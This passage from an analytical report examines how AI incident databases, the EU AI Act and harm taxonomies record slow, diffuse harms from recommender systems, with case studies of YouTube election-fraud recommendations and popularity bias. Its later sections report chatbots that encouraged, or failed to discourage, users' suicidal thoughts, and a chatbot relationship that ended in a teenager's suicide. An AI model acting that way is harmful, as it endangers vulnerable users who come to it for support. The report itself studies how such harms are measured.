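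McGregor and colleagues took the idea from computer security, where a software flaw is recorded separately from an event in which it exposes someone's data. They defined an issue as an alleged harm "that has yet to occur or be detected", and the 2026 guide keeps that wording with near harm added. This definition suits a flaw that nobody has exploited but fits poorly when an experiment has just detected a harm in a population. Elsewhere the guide says issues include recurring concerns not yet tied to a qualifying event, which fits better. Under either description, a measured harm falls in the same tier as a warning about something that may never happen.

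The AI Incident Database introduced issues as a second tier that users can search together with incidents. But each incident has its own number, date, list of harmed parties and list of systems, and the database's page for each company counts incidents by the company's role in them. A report filed only as an issue has no incident number, so it is not included in those counts.

The 2022 proposal also introduced "variants" for recurring harms. A variant is a distinct incident that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. If the checkpoint software misidentified 500 people, the first case would be an incident and the rest could be variants of it, which would save the editors a great deal of work. Variants don't help with diffuse harms, because someone still has to identify each case. Nobody knows which 284,000 people the hypothetical ranking change pushed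 over the line, so their cases could not be recorded as variants.

### A wider definition and a narrower one

The OECD defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly leads to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is anything that could plausibly lead to such an incident.

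Three parts of this definition leave room for slow harm. A circumstance can last for years without anyone noticing when it began. Harm can follow indirectly, for example through creators who start to write more harshly. And a community can be the victim. An official could therefore classify a feed as an incident if the evidence supported the claim that it was gradually making a country more hostile.

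The OECD's monitor is less flexible than its definition because its software starts from news articles. It retrieves clusters of articles tagged with AI concepts, for which the OECD gives the examples of artificial intelligence, machine learning, generative AI, self-driving cars and facial recognition. An article about "Facebook's algorithm" may not carry one of these tags. Whether the software labels a cluster an incident or a hazard also depends on how journalists describe the event. If two of three articles in a cluster describe a hazard, the software labels the whole cluster a hazard, even if its summary suggested an incident.

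The monitor can still record a slow harm when a newspaper runs a feature about it. Mengesha and colleagues found that the monitor often captures trend pieces and composite stories that do not describe a discrete incident. But it also tends to split up coverage spread over time, so it could count three features on teenagers and social media in one year as three incidents, and its total would then measure how often journalists write about the subject.

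AIAAIC's definition of an incident is stricter, requiring a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025). Read literally, this excludes anything gradual, however serious. But the repository also collects controversies and issues, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page, so a public dispute about a feed could qualify as a controversy even if the disputed harm could not qualify as an incident.

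### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The database definitions decide what volunteers and software collect. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is different because it obliges some companies to report. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
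- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list closely resembles the OECD's but omits communities. A more hostile electorate would fit none of the four items unless it led to one of those harms. Inequality between groups is more likely to fit, because showing job adverts mainly to men could breach laws against discrimination.

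Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires serious incident reports only from providers of "high-risk" systems, which are those used in products or fields that the Act lists. The list includes systems for targeting job adverts and systems intended to influence how people vote. An ordinary social media feed is not intended to influence votes, so it falls outside the voting category even if it affects them. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the list, but negotiators left them out of the final law.

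An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 also delayed the obligations for most listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the deadlines as late as 2028. Article 73's reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. Article 55 separately requires reports from providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, but a model that only predicts clicks and replies is not one of those.

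Mengesha and colleagues add that the two kinds of report go to different authorities, and that nobody has to combine them or make them public. They also consider the definition too narrow because it excludes many harms that most people would call serious. Newer laws in California and New York are narrower still, covering a handful of frontier AI developers and events such as catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control.

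| Definition | What must have happened | Link to the AI system | Can society be the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A specific event or traceable series | The harm would probably not have occurred in the same way without it | Yes, as a "social system" |
| OECD | An event, circumstance or series of events | It led to the harm directly or indirectly | Yes, as "communities" |
| AIAAIC | A sudden event that became public | The event relates to AI, algorithms or automation | Not specified |
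| EU AI Act, serious incident | An incident or malfunction | It led to the harm directly or indirectly | Only through one of the four listed harms |

### Event, date, victim and cause

An editor recording the hypothetical ranking change that made every user slightly more hostile would have to fill in the same fields as for a car crash, though some are easier to fill in than they seem.

The event is the hardest requirement to meet. A ranking change is an event, but outsiders often do not know about it, as with Meta's emergency changes in 2020. Without a known change, the editor has no event to record, only a feed that has been running for years and a country that has become more hostile.

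Organised campaigns show how much recording a harm depends on an identifiable event. Atherton and McGregor let editors treat an influence operation as one incident if it has common actors, tools, targets and aims, and Paeth and colleagues cite several long-running Russian disinformation campaigns that the database has recorded. The harm from a campaign can be as diffuse as any harm from a recommender, but the operators' plan lets editors identify the campaign as one incident. There is no such plan when a feed affects public opinion without anyone intending it to. A campaign that persuaded almost nobody can therefore be easier to record than a ranking that slightly changed the opinions of millions of people.

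A missing date is less of an obstacle, because the guide provides a series of fallbacks, ending with the publication date of the editor's main source. Other collections need less precise dates. Turri and Dzombak's *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) lists start and end dates among the AI Incident Database's fields but only a year for AIAAIC. Fallback dates can make charts of the records misleading. If a feed's effect built up from 2018 to 2024 and a newspaper first reported it in 2025, a chart would show a single harm in 2025.

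The victim field can hold "epistemic integrity" or another shared interest, but Atherton and McGregor limit that label to incidents that make it harder for a "bounded audience, institution, or process" to know or verify things. The readers of one forged news site are clearly a bounded audience, but the users of a national platform are one only in a loose sense.

A small harm does not become an incident because it affects many people, either. The guide says that thousands of complaints about a service outage do not make it an incident, and that editors should not use scale "as a substitute for harm". The rule is sensible for outages, but an editor who applied it to the autoplay setting that deprives each user of three minutes of sleep would call that ordinary friction too, and the total loss would go unrecorded.

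Two careful editors could reach opposite answers from the same experiment about whether the case passes the but-for test, depending on how they word the harm. If the harm is that a particular user became dangerously hostile, the ranking change fails the test, because only about 11% of the people above the line were there because of it. The change passes if the harm is the rise in hostility across the population, which would not have happened without it. The guide's phrase "this specific harm" suggests the individual wording, but accepting a social system as the victim allows the population wording.

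Showing cause is a less serious obstacle than identifying an event. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the system in any incident, and they argue that this uncertainty should not stop people from reporting. A large randomised experiment is better evidence of cause than the single news article that many records rely on.

### Six filters before a record exists

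The definition is only the last thing that can keep a harm out. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six stages, and a harm has to pass all of them. The invented ranking change would have trouble at every one:

| Stage | What has to happen | The ranking change |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone could detect it | Only an experiment with thousands of people would show it |
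| Attribution | Someone recognises AI as the cause | Users blame the news, politicians or each other |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The company logs clicks and watch time, not hostility |
| Disclosure | The record reaches somebody who reports it | The company has little reason to publish |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A contributor has to come across the study and submit it |
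| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | An editor may classify it as an issue |

A harm must pass all six stages to be recorded, so the losses compound. Suppose a dramatic accident has a 90% chance of passing each stage and a slow harm has a 50% chance (both figures are invented). The accident would reach the database 53% of the time and the slow harm 1.6% of the time. If the two kinds of harm were equally common, someone who took the database for a fair sample would conclude that accidents were more than 30 times as common.

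The capture stage depends on a small number of people. When Mengesha and colleagues looked at the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors had read an article about an incident and submitted it. If a finding appears only in an economics journal, one of them would have to notice it there.

Mengesha and colleagues expect the funnel to favour acute, novel and obviously AI-related harm to articulate, English-speaking victims with resources. Their example of a harm that probably never gets through is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. No one can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender replaces the model before anyone notices the pattern. The example has to be hypothetical, because a documented case would already have passed several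 of the stages.

If the funnel is right, loosening the definition of an incident would not add many aggregate harms to the databases. The OECD's definition already covers circumstances as well as events, and harm to communities, but the OECD's monitor can find only what newspapers have reported.

More ways to report would help with some diffuse harms. Wei and Heim describe how the United States monitors pesticides, whose victims include farm workers and people who eat the crops. Reports come from workers, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and poison control centres, among others, and pass between state, federal and international bodies. But this network relies largely on people who feel ill and suspect a cause, whereas a user whose hostility has risen by 0.05 standard deviations would not report it.

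### What researchers say their counts leave out

Li and colleagues, who analysed 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, warn that harms which accumulate over time without a single triggering event are unlikely to appear in either collection. Their examples include the loss of human creativity and critical thinking, which could only be measured over months or years. They chose not to guess at such effects from individual cases. When a system copied an artist's work, for instance, they recorded a possible copyright violation but not the long-term devaluation of artists.

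Society appears as a victim in the data, but usually because of a definite event. All but one of the political and economic harms affected society, and those involving malicious use were largely deepfakes about politicians, groups of voters or current events. A deepfake has a creator, a date and a file that anyone can examine. This supports the idea that databases can record harms with a diffuse victim much more easily than harms with a diffuse cause.

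Li and colleagues' main conclusion is that most incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system themselves. But they note that some cumulative harms, such as dependence and weaker critical thinking, may fall mainly on users. If the databases included those harms, users might make up a much larger share of the victims.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reports the same problem in a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The most common specific harm to individual children was sexualisation, with 316 cases, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use. The researchers warn against inferring that sexualisation is more widespread than dependency or subtle persuasion, because dependency and persuasion develop in private and seldom produce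 an event that anybody would report.

The researchers also had a category for the erosion of trust in public information, but they assigned none of the 1,331 incidents to it. Some of the incidents may still have damaged trust, because the researchers gave each one only a single code for harm to the wider population and could have filed such a case under something else.

A slow harm is more likely to be recorded if it ends suddenly. Jiao and colleagues describe how a 14-year-old's relationship with a Character.AI chatbot developed over several months and ended in his suicide. This could have happened without any single message breaking a safety rule. The death provided a date, a victim and news coverage. Other teenagers may have had similar relationships without a crisis, and there would be no reason to record their experiences in the database.

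Neither team measured how large the undercount is. Both inferred it from how the databases work, without comparing the records with an independent count of cumulative harms. The inference is still strong, because a database that requires an event will miss harms that do not produce one.

### Why editors want firm boundaries

The strict rules make records easier to compare. Two robotaxi crash records, for example, each describe one occurrence, with a place, a system and a result. Society-wide harms are harder to compare because they might span a week or a decade, and a single town or the whole world.

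A few broad entries can also dominate a count. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm were described in the AI Incident Database. Two entries matched in 2024, with one conversation each. Twelve matched in 2025, and the estimate rose to between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that summarised many cases, one about a company's own figures for its users and the other about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. If each ranking study counted as an incident with millions of victims, the recorded number of people harmed by AI would depend almost entirely on how many such studies the editors had accepted.

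Firm boundaries also reduce speculation. The database's editors record allegations without deciding whether they are true. This works tolerably well for an allegation that a car hit a cyclist, but it would work less well for an allegation that a feed had polarised a country. Comparisons between platforms' real rankings and chronological feeds have not shown an increase in affective polarisation, but an incident database has no natural place for null results, so it would collect only the positive findings. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise or remove a record when later reporting undermines its central claim, but one null result from a different platform would rarely be enough for that.

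Editors and taxonomists also have limited time. An editor has to write up every new incident, and taxonomists have to label it. As early as 2022, McGregor and colleagues worried that manual work on every event would overwhelm the people doing it.

These are good reasons to keep aggregate harms separate from events, but weaker reasons to group measured harms with hypothetical ones. The event rule selects cases by form rather than strength of evidence, so a lawsuit about one person can lead to an incident record while a randomised experiment on thousands of people may lead only to an issue. Editors could avoid this by splitting the second tier, with one label for harms measured across a population and another for harms that have not happened yet. Incident counts would stay as comparable as they are now.

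### When nothing is recorded

Strict boundaries mostly mislead people who use the database without reading its rules. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers that a lack of records is not evidence that a country or sector has no incidents. Treating sparse or missing data as if no harm had occurred is common enough that Mengesha and colleagues list it among four basic problems with raw incident counts.

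How much an empty record should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the harm was to be recorded. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain harm exists, then searches the database and finds nothing. If the database would have recorded such a harm 53% of the time, as with the accident in the funnel example, the chance that it exists falls to about 32%. If the database would have recorded it only 1.6% of the time, the chance falls to 49.6%. The search has taught them almost nothing. (Both calculations assume that the database never records a harm that did not happen.)

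Incident counts still influence which harms people decide to fix. Li and colleagues argue that prevalence should help determine which risks come first, and they measure it by counting incidents. Jiao and colleagues base most of their recommendations to policymakers, including stronger controls on sexualised images of children, on the most common patterns in their data. The recorded cases are serious enough to support those controls, whatever the database is missing. Ranking harms by their counts is riskier. If a regulator with money for one programme compared 316 cases of one harm with 79 of another, the difference would partly reflect how easily each harm becomes news.

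## How harm taxonomies classify recommender cases

Some recommender cases get into the databases, and annotators or software then label them by type of harm. Later counts of harms to democracy, for example, are counts of those labels. The main taxonomies already have labels for harm to society, but recommender cases can still fit poorly into the records that carry those labels.

### Tangible and intangible harm

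*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the framework behind the taxonomy from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It defines an AI harm by four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Harm definitely occurred in a harm event, whereas a harm issue is a case where it did not occur but there was a reasonable probability that it could have. A harm can qualify even if the system did not malfunction, as long as the harm would not have occurred without the system's behaviour.

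Tangible harm includes injury, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Intangible harm includes harmful content, differential treatment, and violations of rights, privacy or democratic norms. When a child sees a violent video on YouTube, a bystander can observe the video and the child's tears but not the harm itself, which could occur even if the child never cried.

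The version of the framework that CSET applies to the AI Incident Database requires victims of tangible harm to be specific and potentially identifiable, but victims of intangible harm only have to be "characterizable", for instance by race. One of Hoffmann and Frase's examples is Google's advertising system, which showed adverts for criminal-record checks significantly more often on searches for names associated with Black people. This harm is aggregate, so nobody could detect it from one search, but the taxonomy can easily classify it.

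CSET's annotators do not separate events from issues for intangible harms, because the distinction is less clear and news reports seldom give enough detail. This is a sensible response to poor sources, but it puts measured harms and merely possible ones under one label, as the AI Incident Database's issue tier does.

This version also tracks only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to rights or democratic norms. Polarisation could count as harm to democratic norms. Unequal exposure among musicians would count only if it differed by a protected characteristic such as race or sex, or if it cost identifiable musicians money.

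### Looking for a technical failure

The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy is for engineers who want to know why a system went wrong. Annotators record the system's goal, technology and technical failure, and attach their own reasoning and passages from the reports. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the failure might be that the vision software did not recognise a person crossing outside a marked crossing.

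An annotator classifying a case of engagement ranking can fill in the goal and method fields but may have no technical failure to record. If a model accurately predicts that people will reply to an angry post, and the feed therefore shows more angry posts, the software has worked as designed. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the database includes harms without technical failings, such as deepfakes and some society-level harms, and conclude that annotators need not apply GMF to them.

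If an annotator called the weight on replies a failure because the company chose a bad objective, the label would depend on what the annotator thinks a feed is for, which no engineering report can settle.

### Risk domains and severity scores

MIT has two taxonomies of AI risk. The causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy groups risks into seven broad domains, including misinformation and socioeconomic harm, and divides these into more specific subdomains.

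Software applies both taxonomies to the AI Incident Database. According to Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, a language model first summarises an incident, identifies the harms and assigns the risk labels. It then rates the severity of each harm without seeing the commentary in the original reports, because that commentary had led to errors. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* counts 1,600 incidents classified this way, far more than CSET's annotators had labelled by 2024.

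The severity ratings cover ten categories based on CSET's, including harm to democratic norms. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, they run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), a statistical analysis of the data, describes separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm in each category. The indirect rating could be useful for recommenders because it can include effects that pass through other people.

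Scoring the hypothetical ranking change would still be difficult. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations is negligible for almost any one user, which suggests a score of 1. But the shift would also push 284,000 more people to a harmful level of hostility, which could justify a much higher score. An analyst also can't multiply the score by the number of users, because the ratings only rank harms, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

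### Categories for harm to society

Renee Shelby and others reviewed 172 papers and other resources to build the taxonomy in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022). It has five types of harm:

- **Representational:** a system demeans or stereotypes a social group.
- **Allocative:** a system distributes opportunities or resources unfairly.
- **Quality of service:** a system works worse for some people than for others.
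- **Interpersonal:** a system damages relations between people, for example by enabling harassment.
- **Social system:** a system damages society more broadly, including its politics and culture.

Shelby and colleagues found more agreement and deeper research on representational and allocative harms than on some other types. Research on recommenders nevertheless includes plenty of work on social harm. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) cites Shelby's five types, then divides earlier studies into those on societal harms, such as radicalisation and polarisation, and those on individual harms, such as depression.

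AIAAIC's taxonomy has the most detailed vocabulary. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) divides harm into nine types and 69 specific harms. The "Societal and Cultural" type includes information degradation, in which false or low-quality information misleads people or makes them distrust accurate information. "Political and Economic" includes the manipulation of political beliefs, and "Psychological" includes radicalisation and addiction.

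Some of the specific harms have both an individual and a societal version. For example, a person's declining health is a physical harm, while damage to public health is a societal one, and an annotator can give an incident both labels. The annotator also marks each harm as actual or potential. A harm counts as actual only if the sources explicitly state that it occurred, so this label depends partly on how journalists word their articles.

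Abercrombie and colleagues compared nine taxonomies, including their own. Seven cover societal and cultural harm, and the other two cover political and economic harm. Seven also cover physical harm. In the AIAAIC data that *AI Harmonics* (2025) analysed, annotators had recorded societal or cultural harm to the general public in 29 incidents.

### Incident 168: popularity bias on five platforms

Incident 168 in the AI Incident Database, dated 1 March 2022, concerns popularity bias in collaborative filtering (recommending what similar people liked). The record lists Facebook, LinkedIn, YouTube, Twitter and Netflix as both developers and deployers, and the users of all five as the harmed parties. Its two reports are an academic paper on popularity bias and an article about why people with obscure interests get worse product recommendations than their "mainstream" peers.

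MIT's software labelled the case "unequal performance across groups", with an unintentional cause after deployment. The label fits the article well if people with unusual tastes count as a group, and Shelby's quality-of-service category would fit too. The case also has GMF labels, which is reasonable because an engineer can treat popularity bias as a technical weakness of the model.

The date, 1 March 2022, is much harder to defend because the record doesn't identify any event on that day. Both reports are from that year, so the date probably reflects publication. Popularity bias is an ongoing property of a kind of software that platforms had already used for years.

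The list of victims is too broad because it includes every Netflix user who likes hits and gets good recommendations. It is also too narrow because it omits creators whose work the systems seldom show, although they may lose most from unequal exposure. AIAAIC's "opportunity loss" or Shelby's allocative harm would describe their loss, so the omission isn't due to a missing category. CSET's annotators, however, would probably find none of the intangible harms they track, because a taste for obscure music is not a protected characteristic.

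A single record also cannot show whether the problem is getting better or worse on each of the five platforms. Netflix's improvements to its recommender in 2025 made viewing slightly less concentrated, but Incident 168 has no place to record a change on one platform. Under the database's October 2026 rules, an editor would by default file the two reports as an issue, because they describe a pattern rather than a particular event.

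### Incident 348: election-fraud videos on YouTube

The evidence for Incident 348 comes from a much stronger study. Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022) examined whether YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to the people most likely to believe in it, in *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*. They recruited 361 American users through Facebook adverts and collected the data between 29 October and 8 December 2020.

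Participants logged in to their own YouTube accounts and installed a browser extension that recorded the recommendations they saw. The researchers assigned each person a random first video and a fixed rule for the next 20 steps, such as always clicking the second recommendation, so differences between participants' recommendations could not come from what they chose to click during the session. Afterwards, participants answered questions about the election and rated how worried they were about fraudulent ballots from 0 to 100.

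Fraud-related videos were rare for everyone, but the most sceptical participants received about three times as many as the least sceptical. CSMaP's *YouTube more likely to direct election fraud videos to users already skeptical*, a summary from the researchers' centre at New York University, gives the averages as 12 and 4. Each participant saw about 410 recommendations, so these averages are about 2.9% and 1.0% of the total.

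The main analysis used 331 people, after the researchers excluded those who had not followed the instructions. Participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general, and most were Democrats. The difference shrank but persisted when the researchers controlled for age, party and other characteristics. They could not tell whether the algorithm had inferred people's scepticism or responded to channels they already subscribed to.

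*Incident 348* in the AI Incident Database correctly lists YouTube as developer and deployer. MIT's software classified it as "false or misleading information", which fits only in part. The researchers' topic model grouped videos by the words in their titles, descriptions and tags. In the topic most closely associated with fraud, 82 videos endorsed Donald Trump's claims, 84 reported them neutrally and 123 refuted them, according to hand labels. But the extra videos shown to sceptics mostly endorsed the claims or reported them neutrally, and YouTube may have deleted some of the most extreme videos before the labelling began.

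Another MIT subdomain, pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality, is closer to the researchers' concern. AIAAIC's "information degradation", CSET's harm to democratic norms and Shelby's social system harm would also be reasonable choices. GMF fits less well, because a recommender that gives sceptics the videos they are most likely to click has succeeded at its task. Bisbee and colleagues describe a tension between an "effective" recommender and one that delivers misinformation to people inclined to believe it.

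The AI Incident Database lists the harmed party as *YouTube users skeptical of US election results*, and its page for that label lists no other incident. This is an odd choice of victim if the danger was mainly to the country's politics. The recorded date, 1 November 2020, is also odd because it is two days before election day, before there were any results.

The study also did not show that the recommendations changed anyone's beliefs. Its lead author, James Bisbee, told the student newspaper Washington Square News that he did not think the recommendations had radicalised people (*YouTube recommends more election fraud videos to skeptics, NYU study finds*, 2022). He also doubted that eight more recommendations could explain anyone's decision to go to the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

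Under the October 2026 rules, the study would presumptively also be an issue. An editor could argue that YouTube's recommendations during one election were a bounded episode. But the editor would still need to name a harmful consequence, and eight extra recommendations out of 410 are evidence only of exposure.

### One Dutch report, three labels

In May 2026, the Dutch Media Authority warned that social media algorithms were making it harder for people to form informed opinions. The OECD monitor's entry on the warning, *Dutch Media Regulator Warns of Social Media Algorithms Undermining Informed Opinion*, covers five news articles from 19 and 20 May. The monitor's software labelled each article separately.

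| Outlet | Label | Reason the software gave |
|---|---|---|
| RTL Nieuws | Incident | The harm is already happening |
| FOK! | Hazard | Harm is plausible but not reported |
| Marokko Nieuws | Hazard | Harm is plausible but not reported |
| NOS | Complementary information | The article raises awareness and urges a policy response |
| Newsmonkey | Complementary information | The article is mainly a policy discussion |

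The whole entry was labelled a "hazard", with an explanation that matches the one for the FOK! article word for word. Of the ten possible pairs among the five labels, only two agree. This is not a strict test of consistency, because the articles differed, but all five were about the same report.

All five of the software's explanations describe the harm in terms of democracy, public debate or polarisation. For the entry as a whole, it listed the general public and children as the affected groups, "public interest" as the type of harm and recommenders as the type of system. These labels all fit, but "marketing and advertisement", its label for the business function, fits less well.

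The articles got different labels because the software had to classify each one as describing harm that had occurred, harm that might occur, or only a discussion of harm. A regulator's report on a slow change can fit all three categories. Under the AI Incident Database's October 2026 rules, such a report would presumptively count as an "issue" because it describes a general trend.

### What one record stands for

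| Case | Fields that fit | Fields that are forced |
|---|---|---|
| Incident 168 | Technology, unequal performance | Date, all users as victims, one record for five companies |
| Incident 348 | Company, misinformation (in part) | Date, sceptics as the only victims |
| Dutch report | General public, public interest, recommenders | A single choice between incident and hazard |

Most of the forced fields would still be forced under any list of harm types, because they come from treating each case as one event with a date, a set of victims and a yes or no answer to whether harm occurred. Those details describe the harm from a car crash well, but a recommender record could stand for one recommendation, one person's feed, one platform during an election, or a type of software at five companies. Incidents 168 and 348 each add one to the total, although they stand for very different things.

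In Incident 348, sceptics saw 12 fraud-related videos and other users saw 4, out of about 410, over roughly six weeks. This comparison is the most useful information about the incident, but the record has no structured field for it. MIT's data include fields for the number of people, but the figure of 361 is the number of study participants, not the number of people YouTube harmed.

Severity has the same problem. Hoffmann and Frase planned to add severity and spread to CSET's framework so that analysts could combine them to estimate a harm's total impact. That would help analysts assess a small loss affecting many people, such as three minutes of sleep each, but not inequality between creators.

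### Would better guidance be enough?

One objection is that the editors and the software merely filled in these records badly. Clearer instructions might have led an editor to list obscure creators as victims in Incident 168, and MIT's software to choose the broader subdomain for Incident 348. On this view, the databases need better categories and better training for annotators but can keep the incident as their unit.

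Evidence on agreement between annotators gives this view some support. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, that is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Suppose two annotators each decide that 10 of 100 incidents harmed society, and they agree on 88 of the 100. They would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is (88 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or about 0.33. A label that annotators rarely use can therefore get a low score even when they agree on most incidents.

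In *HarmPot* (2024), three annotators rated how much offline harm each of about 500 pieces of social media text might cause, and their agreement was only 0.25. After the researchers merged overlapping categories (race, ethnicity and nationality became "descent"), added some new ones and clarified the guidelines, agreement rose to 0.53 in the second round. The researchers considered this reasonable for such a subjective task and decided to publish each annotator's labels separately instead of pushing for more agreement.

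Annotators' training also seems to affect how much they agree. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tested a taxonomy for AI security incidents on only five incidents and found average agreement of 0.71 among three of the paper's authors. They disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third, and concluded that annotators needed guidelines.

Annotators can disagree about harm even when their instructions are good. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm. In one of their cases, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match in 2020 kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the game. Some people would call that a disappointment, and others would say that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. A guideline could require one answer, but choosing that answer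 would mean taking a side in a disagreement about values.

People also disagree when they judge incidents that harm individuals. When Mengesha and colleagues asked people whether incidents matched a question about injuries from automated vehicles, average agreement between pairs of people was only 0.56, even though the injuries were physical and the events distinct. Jiao and colleagues checked 150 incidents involving children and found acceptable agreement on the type of harm but only moderate agreement on how the system had failed. Low agreement therefore does not prove that the incident is the wrong unit.

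Replacing the software with people would probably not solve the problem either. In Mengesha and colleagues' vehicle test, a language model agreed with people slightly more (0.69) than people agreed with one another, although there were too few pairs for a firm comparison. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for labels on how organisations respond to incidents. Mylius's spot checks suggest that severity ratings may differ from a person's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, with more differences in categories that depend on interpretation.

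People can agree closely when each item they label is small and clearly bounded. In the study behind Incident 348, two people labelled 500 videos as endorsing, refuting, neutrally reporting or not discussing Trump's claims, with a reliability of 0.89. This is consistent with the idea that agreement depends on the size and clarity of the item, but judging what a video argues is also easier than judging whether it harmed a country.

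Agreement on labels also doesn't make them accurate. If the OECD told its software to treat every regulator's warning as complementary information, all five Dutch articles would get the same label, but we would know no more about whether Dutch people had become worse informed. Likewise, every annotator could list the same victims for Incident 168 and still not find a meaningful date for it.

A fairer test would give two groups of annotators the same study, written for one group as an incident record and for the other as a finding about a stated population over a stated period. Both groups would have the same categories and training. If annotators agreed with each other equally often in both groups, and their labels matched the study's findings equally well, the case for keeping the incident as the unit of classification and improving the guidance would be much stronger.

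## Measuring harm as a rate in a population

Epidemiologists usually describe a disease with a rate, such as 30 new cases per 100,000 people a year. They must state the population and period, but they don't need to identify the victims or the day the outbreak began, details that recommender cases tend to lack. Mengesha and colleagues, who described the six-stage funnel that keeps slow harms out of the databases, propose measuring harm from AI the same way.

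An incident count depends on three things: how readily people report harm, how much they use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. If recorded incidents double in a year, any one of these could have doubled while the others stayed the same. Only a rise in how often use leads to harm would mean that the systems had become more dangerous.

### From a question to a trajectory

An analyst using the method first writes a question of the form "Among [subjects] that [are exposed], how many [harms] per [period]?" The subjects can be people, but they can also be posts, conversations or vehicles. The analyst then estimates the total harm and the total exposure (the number of opportunities for that harm) in each of two periods. The evidence for each estimate falls into one of four tiers:

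1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as crash reports that companies must file with a regulator.
2. A combination of partial sources, such as a census and a survey.
3. A plausible range from experts, if no published figures support even a rough estimate.
4. Abstention, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

Incident databases are still useful here because the true total cannot be lower than the number of harms already recorded. Confidence in the final result is only as high as confidence in the weakest estimate.

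Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per exposure, and the two trends together give one of four trajectories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Comparing two periods removes some errors. If a source catches one case in 50 in both years, its counts are far too low but their ratio is right. The ratio becomes wrong if the share caught changes, for instance because a lawsuit has made journalists interested in the subject. The trajectory also doesn't show scale, so a harm labelled "mitigating" can be huge and still growing.

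The method works best when the harm is a distinct event. American regulators received 537 reports of crashes involving self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the miles driven more than tripled, so reported crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. They declined to answer three other questions, about cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams.

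### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main case study concerns conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It asks in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025. No source had counted these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues combined partial ones:

1. **Users.** From published user numbers and shares of web traffic, they estimated that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
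2. **Exposure.** OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that figure to every chatbot gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Harm.** OpenAI had also published tests of how its models responded to difficult conversations of this kind. From these, Mengesha and colleagues put the share of undesired responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. That gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

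Harmful responses grew by a factor of about 1.7 and conversations by a factor of 3, so the rate fell from 0.60 to 0.33 harmful responses per conversation. The trajectory is "mitigating", with medium confidence.

To test how certain this classification was, they let each harm estimate be wrong by a factor of about two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and drew random values many times. This gave mitigating a weight of 58.6%, unclassifiable 31.6% and escalating 9.8%. The label alone makes the answer seem much more certain than it is.

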